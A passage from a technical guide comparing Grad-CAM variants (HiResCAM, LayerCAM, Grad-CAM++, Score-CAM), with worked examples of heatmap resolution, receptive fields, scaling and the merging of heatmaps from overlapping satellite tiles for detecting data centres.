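HiResCAM needs the same forward and backward passes as Grad-CAM. If one linear layer follows the last feature maps, with or without pooling in between, the gradients are fixed multiples of the learned weights. Each value in the signed map is then exactly what that cell contributed to the class score. This guarantee is stronger than the one Grad-CAM offers on networks without pooling. It applies to cells of the last feature maps, not to pixels.

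The guarantee doesn't hold for networks with several layers after the feature maps, such as VGG-16. There, the product of gradient and activation only estimates the cell's contribution, and in the tile with forty fans HiResCAM would leave the cooling yard as dark as Grad-CAM does. Draelos and Carin know of no gradient-based method that gives the guarantee for every network. For sensitive uses, they recommend a network with a single linear layer at the end.

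The comparison of Grad-CAM with HiResCAM used a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 with the pooling removed, because otherwise the two methods would have produced identical heatmaps. Both networks were trained on PASCAL VOC 2012, and the comparison measured how far the heatmaps were from the locations that the model had used. The distance was zero for HiResCAM in every class, while for Grad-CAM on the ResNet variant it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance is zero by construction, since the reference is the HiResCAM map itself. The experiment therefore measures how much averaging the gradients changes the map on these modified networks, and it isn't an independent test of HiResCAM.

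Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the outlines of objects slightly better. On the ResNet variant, its average overlap with them (shared area divided by combined area) was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. For most classes, crowd workers also judged the Grad-CAM highlights larger and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin conclude that averaging tends to spread the highlight beyond the places the model used, which happens to cover more of the object. The spreading can also mislead. In some of their chest-scan examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall as the basis for recognising lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

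### LayerCAM

The maps at earlier layers have more cells, so they could in principle separate a cooling yard from the hall beside it. Grad-CAM works badly at these layers because early feature maps respond to simple patterns that occur all over a tile. A map that responds to straight edges is active along every roof and road, and its single weight brightens or darkens all of them together. *LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) aimed to produce usable heatmaps from several layers and combine them, using coarse maps for the rough location and finer ones for detail.

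Their rule resembles HiResCAM but sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying:

$$L_{ij}^{\text{Layer}} = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k \max(0, g_{ij}^k)\, A_{ij}^k\right)$$

For one layer, LayerCAM takes about as much computation as Grad-CAM. In the counterexample it gives 3 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, which correctly leaves out the harmful cell. But when several feature maps are active in the same cell, LayerCAM counts only the evidence for the class. In the top right corner of the earlier example, where fans contributed 2 and lorries −1, Grad-CAM gives 1 and LayerCAM gives 2. If the lorries had contributed −3, the corner would have lowered the score overall and Grad-CAM would have left it dark, but LayerCAM would still show 2. Its values therefore don't add up to the class score, even on a network with pooling and one linear layer.

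Cai argues that methods of this kind confuse finding objects with explaining the model. Cai's example is a heatmap for "orchid", the class the network considered least likely, on a picture of a cat and a dog. A good explanation should not highlight the animals, and Cai counts LayerCAM among the methods that produce misleading maps in such cases. LayerCAM can still be the better choice for locating small objects. *On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector for seals in aerial photographs and found LayerCAM's brightest pixel inside 95% of the labelled boxes, against 70% for HiResCAM.

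### Grad-CAM++

In *Grad-CAM++* (2017), Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues observed that Grad-CAM often misses some of the objects when an image contains several of the same class, and often covers only part of a single object. They explain this with three feature maps of 80 cells each, which respond to different parts of an object and are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the activation and the gradient are both 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere, averaging the gradients gives channel weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part appears 7.5 times fainter than the largest. On a data-centre tile, a small group of chillers could appear fainter than a large bank of cooling towers for the same reason.

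Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and replaces the plain average of the rest with a weighted sum. In the version that most programs use, the channel weight is

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} q_{ij}^k \max(0, g_{ij}^k), \qquad q_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{2 + g_{ij}^k \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k}$$

where $q_{ij}^k$ is zero if the gradient is zero. For the three maps above, the weights become 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, so the small parts fade much less. The method needs only one backward pass, like Grad-CAM.

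The formula treats each cell separately but still gives one weight per feature map, so Draelos and Carin's objection applies. In the counterexample, the factor for the top left cell is 1/(2 + 3 × 5) = 1/17 and the channel weight is 3/17. Multiplying the feature map by this positive weight again makes the top right corner the brightest, and the scaled heatmap is the same as Grad-CAM's.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, also doubt that the weighting works as intended. The derivation has only one equation per class for a large number of factors, and it treats these factors as constants although they depend on the activations. In practice, the second term in the denominator is usually small, which puts the factors close to one half. For a sample picture on VGG-16, most lay between about 0.48 and 0.53, and they also clustered near one half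 across 10,000 photographs. When the factors are nearly equal, a pattern that covers more cells again gets more weight, and the rule is practically Grad-CAM with negative gradients removed. The denominator can also come close to zero, which in a few cases produced factors below −1.3 million or above 500,000.

On a network with pooling and one linear layer, removing negative gradients discards every feature map that lowers the class score. Grad-CAM++ then gives nearly the same heatmap as LayerCAM, and the lorries in the data-centre example no longer darken any part of the heatmap. Lerma and Lucas also found programs labelled Grad-CAM that remove negative gradients, so it is worth checking the code before comparing heatmaps from different studies.

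### Score-CAM

None of these rules helps when the gradient is close to zero because the score has levelled off. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore avoids gradients and measures each feature map's effect by running the network again. The procedure for one tile is as follows.

1. Store the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the tile and stretch its values to the range 0 to 1.
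3. Multiply the tile by each enlarged map, so that only the regions where the map is active stay visible, and record the class score for each masked tile.
4. Convert these scores into weights that add up to one, using a softmax over the feature maps.
5. Add up the weighted feature maps and remove negative values.

If a feature map that responds to fans were used to mask the tile with forty fans, the cooling yard would stay visible, and the masked tile could score highly even though the gradient is close to zero. In one of the paper's examples, the feature map covering an animal's head had the largest gradient-based weight of the three shown, but keeping only that region raised the score the least.

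Score-CAM's weights come from a softmax, which never produces a negative weight, so a feature map that responds to lorries can get a small weight but can't count against the class. Each feature map also still has only one weight, and Score-CAM would make the top right corner of the counterexample the brightest. As in the occlusion test, the masked tiles may look unlike anything in the training data. Score-CAM's values aren't guaranteed to add up to the class score, and a bright cell didn't necessarily raise that score.

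Score-CAM is also slow, because it runs the network once for every feature map, and the last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. Cai reports that Score-CAM takes over 32 hours for the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs on this network, against 30 minutes for Grad-CAM. At the same speeds, the 7,744 overlapping tiles of the satellite scene described earlier would take about five hours with Score-CAM and less than five minutes with Grad-CAM. An analyst could reduce this time by running Score-CAM only on the tiles that the classifier labels as data centres.

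### How the variants compare

A common test multiplies the picture by the heatmap, which fades the regions where the heatmap is dark, and measures the percentage drop in the class probability. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported an average drop on VGG-16 of 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM. *Score-CAM* reported a much smaller difference between the two, with 45.5% for Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% for Grad-CAM, and a drop of only 31.5% for Score-CAM. Score-CAM may have an advantage in this test because it chooses its weights in a similar way.

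Cai's larger comparison from 2025 reverses the order of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. On all four ResNets in the study, Grad-CAM did better on five of six measures. The differences were small. On ResNet-50, the average drop was 13.8% for Grad-CAM and 14.3% for Grad-CAM++. Cai's own variant, which also uses second derivatives, performed almost the same as Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, HiResCAM had a larger drop than Grad-CAM++, 25.1% against 22.4%, but its heatmaps also covered less of the picture. A map scores better on this test when it leaves more of the picture visible, so the larger drop doesn't show that HiResCAM describes the network less accurately.

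Another test, deletion, removes pixels from the image, starting where the heatmap is brightest, and records how quickly the probability falls. A lower average probability is better. *Score-CAM* reports a lower average for Score-CAM than for Grad-CAM++ on photographs, 0.077 against 0.082. *CF-CAM* (2025) found the opposite order on chest X-rays, with 0.617 for Score-CAM and 0.587 for Grad-CAM++. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that Score-CAM was more faithful than most other methods, but that no ranking was consistent across networks and settings.

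More recent work has not settled which method is best. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM with a new method on pictures of birds and pets. The new method did best on deletion and on insertion, which reveals the brightest pixels first, but Score-CAM overlapped best with the outlines of the animals. A review, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), notes that the papers on gradient-based variants do not share a benchmark and finds that none of the methods it compares is best in every respect. Most of these comparisons come from papers that introduce a new method, which usually scores best.

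The differences can even disappear under a more demanding test. *NObSP* (2026) reports that all the class activation methods it compared scored close to zero on a pixel-level measure of faithfulness because their maps are too coarse, so it relies mainly on a measure for whole regions.

### The solar-panel comparison

Burger, Wijnhoven and You (2023), in *Exploring Different Levels of Supervision for Detecting and Localizing Solar Panels*, compared several variants on aerial images, in a task much like finding cooling equipment. They cut images of four Californian cities into tiles about 67 metres wide (200 by 200 pixels) and trained a ResNet-50 to recognise tiles with solar panels. For tiles the classifier correctly labelled positive, they kept the part of the heatmap above a threshold and compared it with outlines of the panels using the Dice score. This is twice the shared area divided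 by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Dice score | Tiles where the highlight missed every panel | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.377 | 0.71% | 4 min 38 s |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 | 0.83% | 4 min 39 s |
| HiResCAM | 0.385 | 1.56% | 12 min 33 s |

These differences are too small to recommend one method over another. The scores are averages over three trained models, and Burger and colleagues did not report standard deviations below 0.03. That cutoff is more than twice the largest gap between the methods' Dice scores. The threshold had a much larger effect than the choice of method. Burger and colleagues used the best threshold for each method, which was 0.7 in every case, and raising it to 0.9 reduced Grad-CAM's Dice score from 0.377 to 0.210. An object detector trained with boxes around the panels reached 0.722.

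Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should give identical maps at the last layer of a standard ResNet-50, so their difference here is surprising. Burger and colleagues do not say which layer they used. An earlier layer or a change to the final part of the network could explain the difference. HiResCAM needs almost the same arithmetic as Grad-CAM, so its longer running time is also hard to attribute to the rule itself and may come from the software.

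All the methods highlighted the same general areas. In tiles with many separate panels, the heatmaps were often bright on only some of them. Burger and colleagues attribute this to the task, since one panel is enough to make a tile positive. The data-centre classifier could likewise rely on only half of a cooling yard. If so, a variant that highlighted the whole yard would match its outline better but describe the classifier less accurately.

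## Resolution, receptive field and colour scale

Every variant first produces a small grid of numbers. Much of what an analyst sees in the heatmap comes from the later steps that enlarge, rescale and colour this grid.

### From 49 cells to a smooth picture

A standard ResNet halves the width and height of its feature maps five times, so a tile of 224 by 224 pixels produces final maps of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell spans 32 pixels, or 16 metres on the ground at 50 centimetres per pixel. The heatmap for the 112-metre tile therefore has 49 values.

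This is enough to separate a cooling yard at one end of a hall from loading bays 80 metres away at the other, but not to separate fans from the chillers they sit on, or a narrow row of chillers from the edge of the roof. A row 5 metres wide fills less than a third of the cells it runs through, and the rest of each cell is roof, shadow or bare ground. Two groups of chillers appear as two spots only if the heatmap has a darker cell between them. A gap narrower than 16 metres can't contain a whole cell, and a gap of up to 32 metres may not, depending on how it lies across the grid.

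Finer grids have the same problem with smaller objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps of 14 by 14 cells to train a network to outline objects, the network missed some very thin bicycles, and they suspect that the maps' low resolution was the cause. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) notes that its grid, also 14 by 14 cells, cannot resolve the boundaries of individual fingers.

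To lay the grid over the tile, the program enlarges it, usually by bilinear interpolation. Each pixel gets a weighted average of the four nearest cells, with more weight for the closer ones. Between the centres of two neighbouring cells with values $a$ and $b$, the value at a fraction $t$ of the way is

$$(1-t)\,a + t\,b$$

If two neighbouring cells have values of 8 and 0, a pixel a quarter of the way from the first to the second gets 6, although the network computed no separate value for that pixel. The enlarged map has 50,176 values, all interpolated from the original 49.

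Interpolation always turns a single bright cell surrounded by zeros into the same rounded spot, 32 metres across at its base, whether the cell responded to a fan, a lorry or a skylight. It also places the line where the brightness falls to half its maximum 8 metres from the centre in each of the four main directions. The spot's smooth outline therefore doesn't trace the shape of anything on the ground, although it looks as if it does.

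Drawing each cell as a plain square shows the heatmap's resolution more accurately than a smooth map does. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods on eight networks, shows such a grid beside the smooth map for three of the networks. It attributes the square patterns in their heatmaps to enlarging a grid of 7 by 7 cells by a factor of 32. An analyst who sees a straight edge in a heatmap should therefore check whether it follows a wall or the border of a cell.

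A tighter highlight can also be less faithful. In the sign-language study, the Grad-CAM++ maps fitted closely around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. In the deletion test, where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.081, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.110, and removing pixels at random scored 0.211. According to the study, Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM because its tighter maps left out context around the fingers that the network used.

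### Choosing an earlier layer

An analyst who wants smaller cells can use feature maps from an earlier layer. A ResNet-50 has four groups of blocks, and the grid has fewer cells in each successive group.

| Output of | Grid for a 224-pixel tile | Pixels per cell | Width of a cell on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 56 by 56 | 4 | 2 m |
| Second group | 28 by 28 | 8 | 4 m |
| Third group | 14 by 14 | 16 | 8 m |
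| Fourth group | 7 by 7 | 32 | 16 m |

An early layer with cells 2 metres wide could in principle locate a single chiller, but plain Grad-CAM works badly at early layers. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on a 200-layer ResNet, using an image of a cat and a dog. Heatmaps from anywhere in the last group of blocks located the right animal, but those from earlier groups, where the grid has a different size, did not. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behaved similarly. Even moving from 16-metre to 8-metre cells may therefore mean that a plain Grad-CAM heatmap no longer locates the class. LayerCAM was designed for these earlier layers.

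Another option is to enlarge the tile before classifying it. Average pooling works on a grid of any size, so a standard ResNet accepts a tile stretched to 448 pixels and produces 14 by 14 cells, each 8 metres wide on the ground. *CAMERAS* extends this by fusing feature maps and gradients from several image sizes into one finer map. However, fans in the stretched tile look twice as large as those in the training images, so the classifier may respond differently to them. The heatmap would then partly explain its response to the stretched tile rather than to the original.

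### What can influence a cell

In a ResNet-50, a cell's receptive field covers the entire tile, though pixels near the field's centre usually have the most influence. The evidence for a 16-metre cell may therefore come from outside those 16 metres, even when the cell is correct.

Luo and colleagues measured how wide the influential region is in practice. They started a backward pass with a gradient of 1 at the central cell of the last layer and recorded the gradient at every input pixel. For a ResNet that labelled street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the region with substantial influence was only about 100 pixels wide before training and nearly 150 after it. If the data-centre classifier is similar, a cell that looks 16 metres wide in the heatmap may depend on an area 75 metres wide. A cell over bare roof could therefore be bright because of a cooling yard 30 metres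 away. Since the width depends on the network, its training and the image, it is better to repeat the measurement on the data-centre classifier than to use this figure.

The centre of the receptive field may not lie where the heatmap suggests either. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a formula for it. Counting cells and pixels from zero, the centre for cell $u$ is

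$$c_u = -P + uS + \frac{r-1}{2}$$

where $r$ is the width of the receptive field, $S$ is the distance between the centres of neighbouring cells, and $P$ is how far the first cell's receptive field extends beyond the edge of the image. For ResNet-50, the listed values are $r = 483$, $S = 32$ and $P = 239$, which puts the first centre at pixel 2. Enlargement treats the first cell as a square from pixel 0 to pixel 31, with its centre at 15.5. The heatmap is therefore shifted by 13.5 pixels, or about 7 metres, to the right and downwards. The same calculation for VGG-16 gives 15.5 and no shift. Programs pad the edges of an image differently, so the exact shift can vary, but 7 metres is enough to move a highlight from a row of chillers onto the roof beside it.

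### Highlights on parts of the image that the model cannot use

A cell can also be bright even when the network ignores it completely. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, using networks they had prevented from using the lower part of the image.

They first proved a theorem about a small, untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, which produces feature maps of $h$ by $w$ cells. Max pooling reduces these to $h'$ by $w'$ cells, and a single linear layer with a separate weight for each cell computes the class score. All weights are random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, except that the linear weights for the lower half of the maps are fixed at zero. Apart from a narrow strip at the border, the lower half of the image then has no influence on the score. If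 there are more than 20 filters, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map at any cell satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{ij}\right] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\; \frac{\tau^2}{hw}\, \lVert m_{ij} \rVert$$

where $\lVert m_{ij} \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch under the filter. The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and it makes no difference whether the patch lies in the upper or the lower half.

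This happens because each channel weight is an average over the whole map, so it applies to the lower half too. In an untrained network the channel weights are random and centred on zero, so a given cell of the signed raw map is as likely to be positive as negative. Grad-CAM then removes the negative values, and the average of what remains is above zero. The theorem covers only random weights and doesn't establish whether training would remove the effect, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues name as its main limitation.

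Their experiment therefore used a trained network, a version of VGG-16 without the last max pooling. Its last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, and the researchers fixed the weights for the bottom nine rows at zero throughout training. Those rows correspond to the bottom 144 pixel rows of the image, but the receptive fields of the remaining cells extend up to 90 pixel rows into that area, so only the bottom 54, or 24% of the image, have no influence on the output. The network still classified 66.5% of the ImageNet validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction.

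The researchers then made two sets of 100 pictures with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable strip. They made each picture in the first set by joining pieces of two photographs, and used an image generator for the second set. They then divided the size of the heatmap in the strip by the size of the whole heatmap, where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. A uniformly bright map would score 49%, and a map that was dark throughout the strip would score 0%.

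| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Every method with one weight per feature map highlighted the strip to some extent, including Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which do not use gradients. Enlargement can't explain this, because the nearest cells that the network uses are more than 80 pixels above the strip. But the pictures were chosen to provoke the error. The second animal strongly activates the same feature maps as the first, and a strip of grass would probably have been darker. The result also varied a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs.

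HiResCAM avoids the error because it multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which is zero in the bottom nine rows. LayerCAM was not tested, but it also multiplies cell by cell, so it should leave the strip dark too. However, HiResCAM's maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% had no influence on the score. The pixels in between could change the score through the receptive fields of cells higher up, and HiResCAM assigns their influence to those cells.

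The error can't arise at the last feature maps of a standard ResNet, where average pooling gives every cell the same weight. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave extending their theory to ResNet-like networks for future work. Few ordinary classifiers have a region whose weights are exactly zero, but a VGG-type data-centre classifier might have learned small weights near the edges of its tiles if the cooling equipment in the training images was mostly near the centre. Grad-CAM could then highlight equipment at the edge that barely affected the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also note that Grad-CAM passes a well-known set of randomisation tests, so passing them doesn't rule out this error.

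### Scaling each map by its own maximum

Before display, most programs scale the heatmap to the range 0 to 1. Cai gives the usual order as scaling, enlarging and overlaying. The simplest rule divides the map by its own largest value:

$$\hat{L}_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij}}{\max_{a,b} L_{ab}}$$

Suppose the raw map has a maximum of 8 for one tile and 0.4 for another. Scaling sets both maximums to 1, so both tiles have an equally red spot. On a standard ResNet, setting the brightest cell to zero in every feature map would lower the data-centre score by 8 in the first tile and 0.4 in the second. If the score for "other" stayed the same, the odds of "data centre" would fall by a factor of about 3,000 in the first tile and 1.5 in the second.

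Dividing a heatmap by its own maximum discards useful information. Selvaraju and colleagues used the maximum in a modified version of the pointing game, which tests whether the brightest point of a heatmap lies on the labelled object. They made heatmaps for the five most probable classes of each photograph and rejected a class as absent if its map's maximum fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM reached an accuracy of 70.58% on this modified game, against 60.30% for c-MWP. No threshold could have separated absent classes from present ones if each map had first been divided by its own maximum.

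To compare tiles, an analyst can divide all their maps by the same number, such as the largest value in the set. The second tile's brightest cell would then be at 5% of the scale and almost invisible. This works only for maps from the same network, layer and target, because the size of the raw values depends on all three. A simpler remedy is to print the raw maximum and the class score beside each picture. The choice of scale matters more when a program merges the heatmaps of many tiles into one.

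Some programs also subtract the smallest value before dividing, which can exaggerate small differences. For example, the raw map of a tile filled with pale roof might range only from 5 to 6. After scaling, the weakest cell is 0 and the strongest is 1, so the picture shows a hot spot even though every cell raised the score by a similar amount.

### Thresholds and colours

A program turns a heatmap into an outline by keeping only the values above a threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the maximum to draw their boxes, while 70% worked best in the solar-panel comparison. The size of the outline depends mostly on this choice. For a single bright cell surrounded by zeros, the 15% threshold gives an outline about 27 metres wide, and the 70% threshold gives one about 10 metres wide.

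Other studies keep a fixed share of the image. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested classifiers of endoscopy pictures, compared the brightest 20% of each heatmap with a doctor's outlines of polyps. On a data-centre tile, this rule would always mark about 2,500 square metres, even if hardly anything in the tile had raised the score. The study also measured the share of the heatmap's total brightness that falls inside the outline, which needs no threshold. An evenly bright heatmap would score the same as the share of the picture that the polyp covers.

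Tuning a threshold can also make heatmaps look more sensible. In *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans*, Chamas, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Masquelier (2024) compared heatmaps with the places people had marked as most useful for recognising an object. They changed Grad-CAM to remove negative activations before adding up the feature maps, and then cut off scaled values below 0.3. The rank correlation with the human maps rose from 0.61 to 0.71 for ResNet-50, and from −0.04 to 0.71 for ConvFormer, a network whose activations can be negative. They chose 0.3 because it gave the best results on the same human data. They also changed two steps at once, so the gain can't be credited to the threshold alone. Closer agreement with people also doesn't show that the new maps describe the networks better.

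Colour adds further distinctions that are not in the numbers. The common rainbow colour scale runs from blue through green and yellow to red, and the eye tends to see borders where the hue changes quickly, even if the values change evenly. In a plain Grad-CAM map, blue covers both places that had no effect and places that lowered the score. The meaning of the colours also varies. In the opening figure of *Grad-CAM*, red marks evidence for the class in the Grad-CAM pictures, while blue marks it in the occlusion maps beside them. A semi-transparent overlay mixes with the image beneath, so the same value looks different on a white roof and on dark asphalt. Including a colour bar with raw values and a copy of the tile without the overlay avoids most of these misreadings.

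### Vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide the tile into patches, for example a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. The network represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, self-attention adds to each token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. To apply Grad-CAM, a program arranges the tokens back into a grid and treats each position in the list as a feature map. Each heatmap cell then corresponds to one patch, but that patch's token may contain information from anywhere in the tile, and nearby pixels may not matter most. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) calls this mixing one of the main obstacles to interpreting such networks and presents a transformer in which patches do not exchange information. Its class score is a sum of contributions from separate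 patches, but the design loses some accuracy.

The choice of layer in a vision transformer depends on how the model computes the class score. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to the normalisation step after the last block of layers, which works if the classifier averages the patch tokens. Many vision transformers instead compute the score from a separate classification token. The patch tokens that leave the last block then don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM has to use tokens from an earlier point. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published uses, found that some papers describe the input to Grad-CAM only as a "feature map" or "attention map". Readers of such a paper can't tell whether its heatmap shows which patches contributed to the score or how strongly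 the classification token was connected to them.

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ may also behave differently. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found that small changes to the image affected both methods' maps about equally when the network mixed information only locally. In networks where every token exchanges information with every other, Grad-CAM++ became unstable, and for one of them it produced a nearly empty map.

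## Merging the heatmaps of overlapping tiles

The steps so far produce one heatmap per tile, but an analyst usually wants a single map of the scene. The 10,000-pixel scene from the first section yields 7,744 tiles at a stride of 112 pixels, and most points in it have four heatmap values, which may disagree. OSGeo's *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), the abstract of a talk on analysing large geospatial images, notes that overlapping tiles only shift the burden to resolving conflicting predictions later. Heatmaps can conflict in the same way, and the rule used to resolve them can change a pixel's brightness threefold.

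### The procedure

The simplest way to merge heatmaps is to average them.

1. Cut the scene into tiles at a fixed stride and record each tile's position.
2. Compute a heatmap for each tile and enlarge it to the size of the tile.
3. Create two empty grids the size of the scene, one for totals and one for counts.
4. Add each heatmap to the totals at the tile's position, and add 1 to the count of every pixel in the tile.
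5. Divide the totals by the counts.

A more general version gives each tile a weight. Write $H_t(x)$ for the enlarged heatmap of tile $t$ at pixel $x$ of the scene, and $w_t(x)$ for the tile's weight there. The merged map is

$$H(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \ni x} w_t(x)\, H_t(x)}{\sum_{t \ni x} w_t(x)}$$

where both sums run over the tiles that contain $x$. If every weight is 1, the denominator is the coverage count $N(x)$ and the formula gives the plain average.

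Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Histological diagnosis of unprocessed breast core-needle biopsy via stimulated Raman scattering microscopy*, used the plain average on microscope images of breast tissue. Stitching together the heatmaps of separate patches had not given them a complete map that looked good, so they ran Grad-CAM on overlapping patches of 450 by 450 pixels and gave each pixel the mean of its values. For their final figures, they moved the patch 50 pixels at a time, which places a pixel well inside the image in 81 patches.

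With 224-pixel tiles and a stride of 112, a pixel in the scene's interior lies in four tiles. A pixel within 112 pixels of one edge lies in two, and a pixel in a corner lies in one. If the program leaves out the division, the interior looks twice as bright as the margins and four times as bright as the corners, even if all the tile heatmaps are identical. This is an easy mistake to make. A reply in *Applying a semantic segmentation classifier to a large image*, a discussion on the PyTorch programming library's forum, warns that the library's function for reassembling patches adds values wherever patches overlap.

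The count may also differ from four in the interior. In the example scene, the last full tile in each row ends 32 pixels before the edge, which leaves a strip with a count of zero. Adding a column and a row of tiles flush with the edges would cover the strip, but these tiles would overlap their neighbours by more than half, so some pixels would lie in six tiles and a few in nine.

### Seams, margins and centre-weighting

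The set of tiles that contain a pixel changes at lines 112 pixels apart, where two tiles end and two others begin. If the two that end have a value of 1 along the line and the two that begin have a value of 0, the plain average drops by 0.5 from one pixel to the next. Without overlap it could drop by 1, so overlapping the tiles by half halves the largest possible jump, but it also doubles the number of lines where a jump can occur. The lines are 56 metres apart on the ground, and a straight edge at that spacing could be mistaken for the wall of a building.

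*SESS* (Tursun, Denman and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that merges saliency maps from patches of a photograph. The merged map still had visible edges between patches, so Tursun and colleagues blurred it to remove them. Blurring makes the map look better, but the heatmaps on either side of an edge disagree as much as before.

Centre-weighting deals with seams during the merging itself. It gives a pixel more weight in tiles where it lies near the centre and less in tiles where it lies near the border. A simple choice is a weight that falls in a straight line from 1 at the centre to 0 at the border in each direction. With tiles that overlap by half, each tile then fades out exactly as its neighbour fades in, and the seams disappear. *TreeSegNet* (2018), a network that labels every pixel of an aerial image, uses a bell-shaped weight instead:

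$$g(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\, \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_0)^2 + (y-y_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $(x_0, y_0)$ is the centre of the tile and $\sigma$ is 0.5 by default. If the tile's coordinates run from −1 to 1, the weight at the midpoint of an edge is still 14% of the weight at the centre, so a faint seam can remain.

The centre of a tile is also likely to be more reliable than its edges. *ResUNet-a* (2019), which presents another network for labelling aerial images, explains that pixels near the edge of a window get less reliable labels because the network has no information from beyond the edge. If a tile border cuts a row of chillers in half, the data-centre classifier may not recognise them, even though a neighbouring tile shows the whole row.

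Centre-weighting can't help in the corners of the scene, because only one tile covers each corner and its weight cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Along the edges, centre-weighting can only shift weight between two tiles. *TreeSegNet* supplies the missing surroundings by mirroring the image at its border, but part of the resulting heatmap may then highlight equipment that exists only in the mirrored area. An analyst can avoid the problem if imagery is available that extends at least 112 pixels beyond the area of interest.

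These arguments come from work on predictions, where the aim is the best guess about what is on the ground. A heatmap, however, explains a score the classifier has already given. Centre-weighting makes fans at a tile's border fainter in the merged heatmap, even if they are the reason the tile scored highly.

### One pixel in four tiles

Suppose a pixel lies near the northern edge of a data hall's roof, and four overlapping tiles contain it. Tiles A and B extend north over the cooling yard. Tiles C and D extend south over plain roof, and the classifier rejects both.

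| Tile | Raw value at the pixel | Largest raw value in the tile | Scaled value | Probability of "data centre" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Suppose also that 8 is the largest raw value in the whole scene. The pixel's brightness in the merged map then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
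|---|---|---|
| Scale each tile, then average | (0.75 + 1 + 1 + 0.4) / 4 | 0.79 |
| Average the raw values, then divide by 8 | (6 + 4 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 4 / 8 | 0.33 |
| Take the largest scaled value | max(0.75, 1, 1, 0.4) | 1 |
| Weight the scaled values by probability and divide by the sum of the probabilities | 1.805 / 2.08 | 0.87 |
| Weight the scaled values by probability and divide by the number of tiles | 1.805 / 4 | 0.45 |

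Scaling each tile by its own maximum discards the information that the heatmaps of C and D are very weak. The pixel is the brightest point in tile C's nearly empty map, so it counts as much as the brightest point in tile B. C and D contribute 0.35 of the 0.79 in the first row, but less than 0.02 on the common scale of the second row. Most of the difference between the two results therefore comes from tiles that the classifier rejected. The rest comes from tile B, where scaling by the tile's own maximum turns a raw value of 4 into 1 instead of 0.5.

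Across a whole scene, this rule fills fields and car parks with bright spots, but researchers do use it. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026), a paper on outlining brain tumours in three-dimensional scans, describes computing a Grad-CAM map for each patch, scaling the maps to the range 0 to 1, and reassembling them into a map of the whole scan. Yang and colleagues' methods section doesn't state whether they scaled the patch heatmaps before averaging them, although this could considerably change how healthy tissue looks.

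Taking the largest scaled value makes the problem worse, because a single rejected tile can turn a pixel fully red. Averaging the raw values is the safest of the three rules, but it does not always keep rejected tiles dark, because a tile with a low score can still have a bright heatmap after the program removes the negative values.

### Weighting by probability

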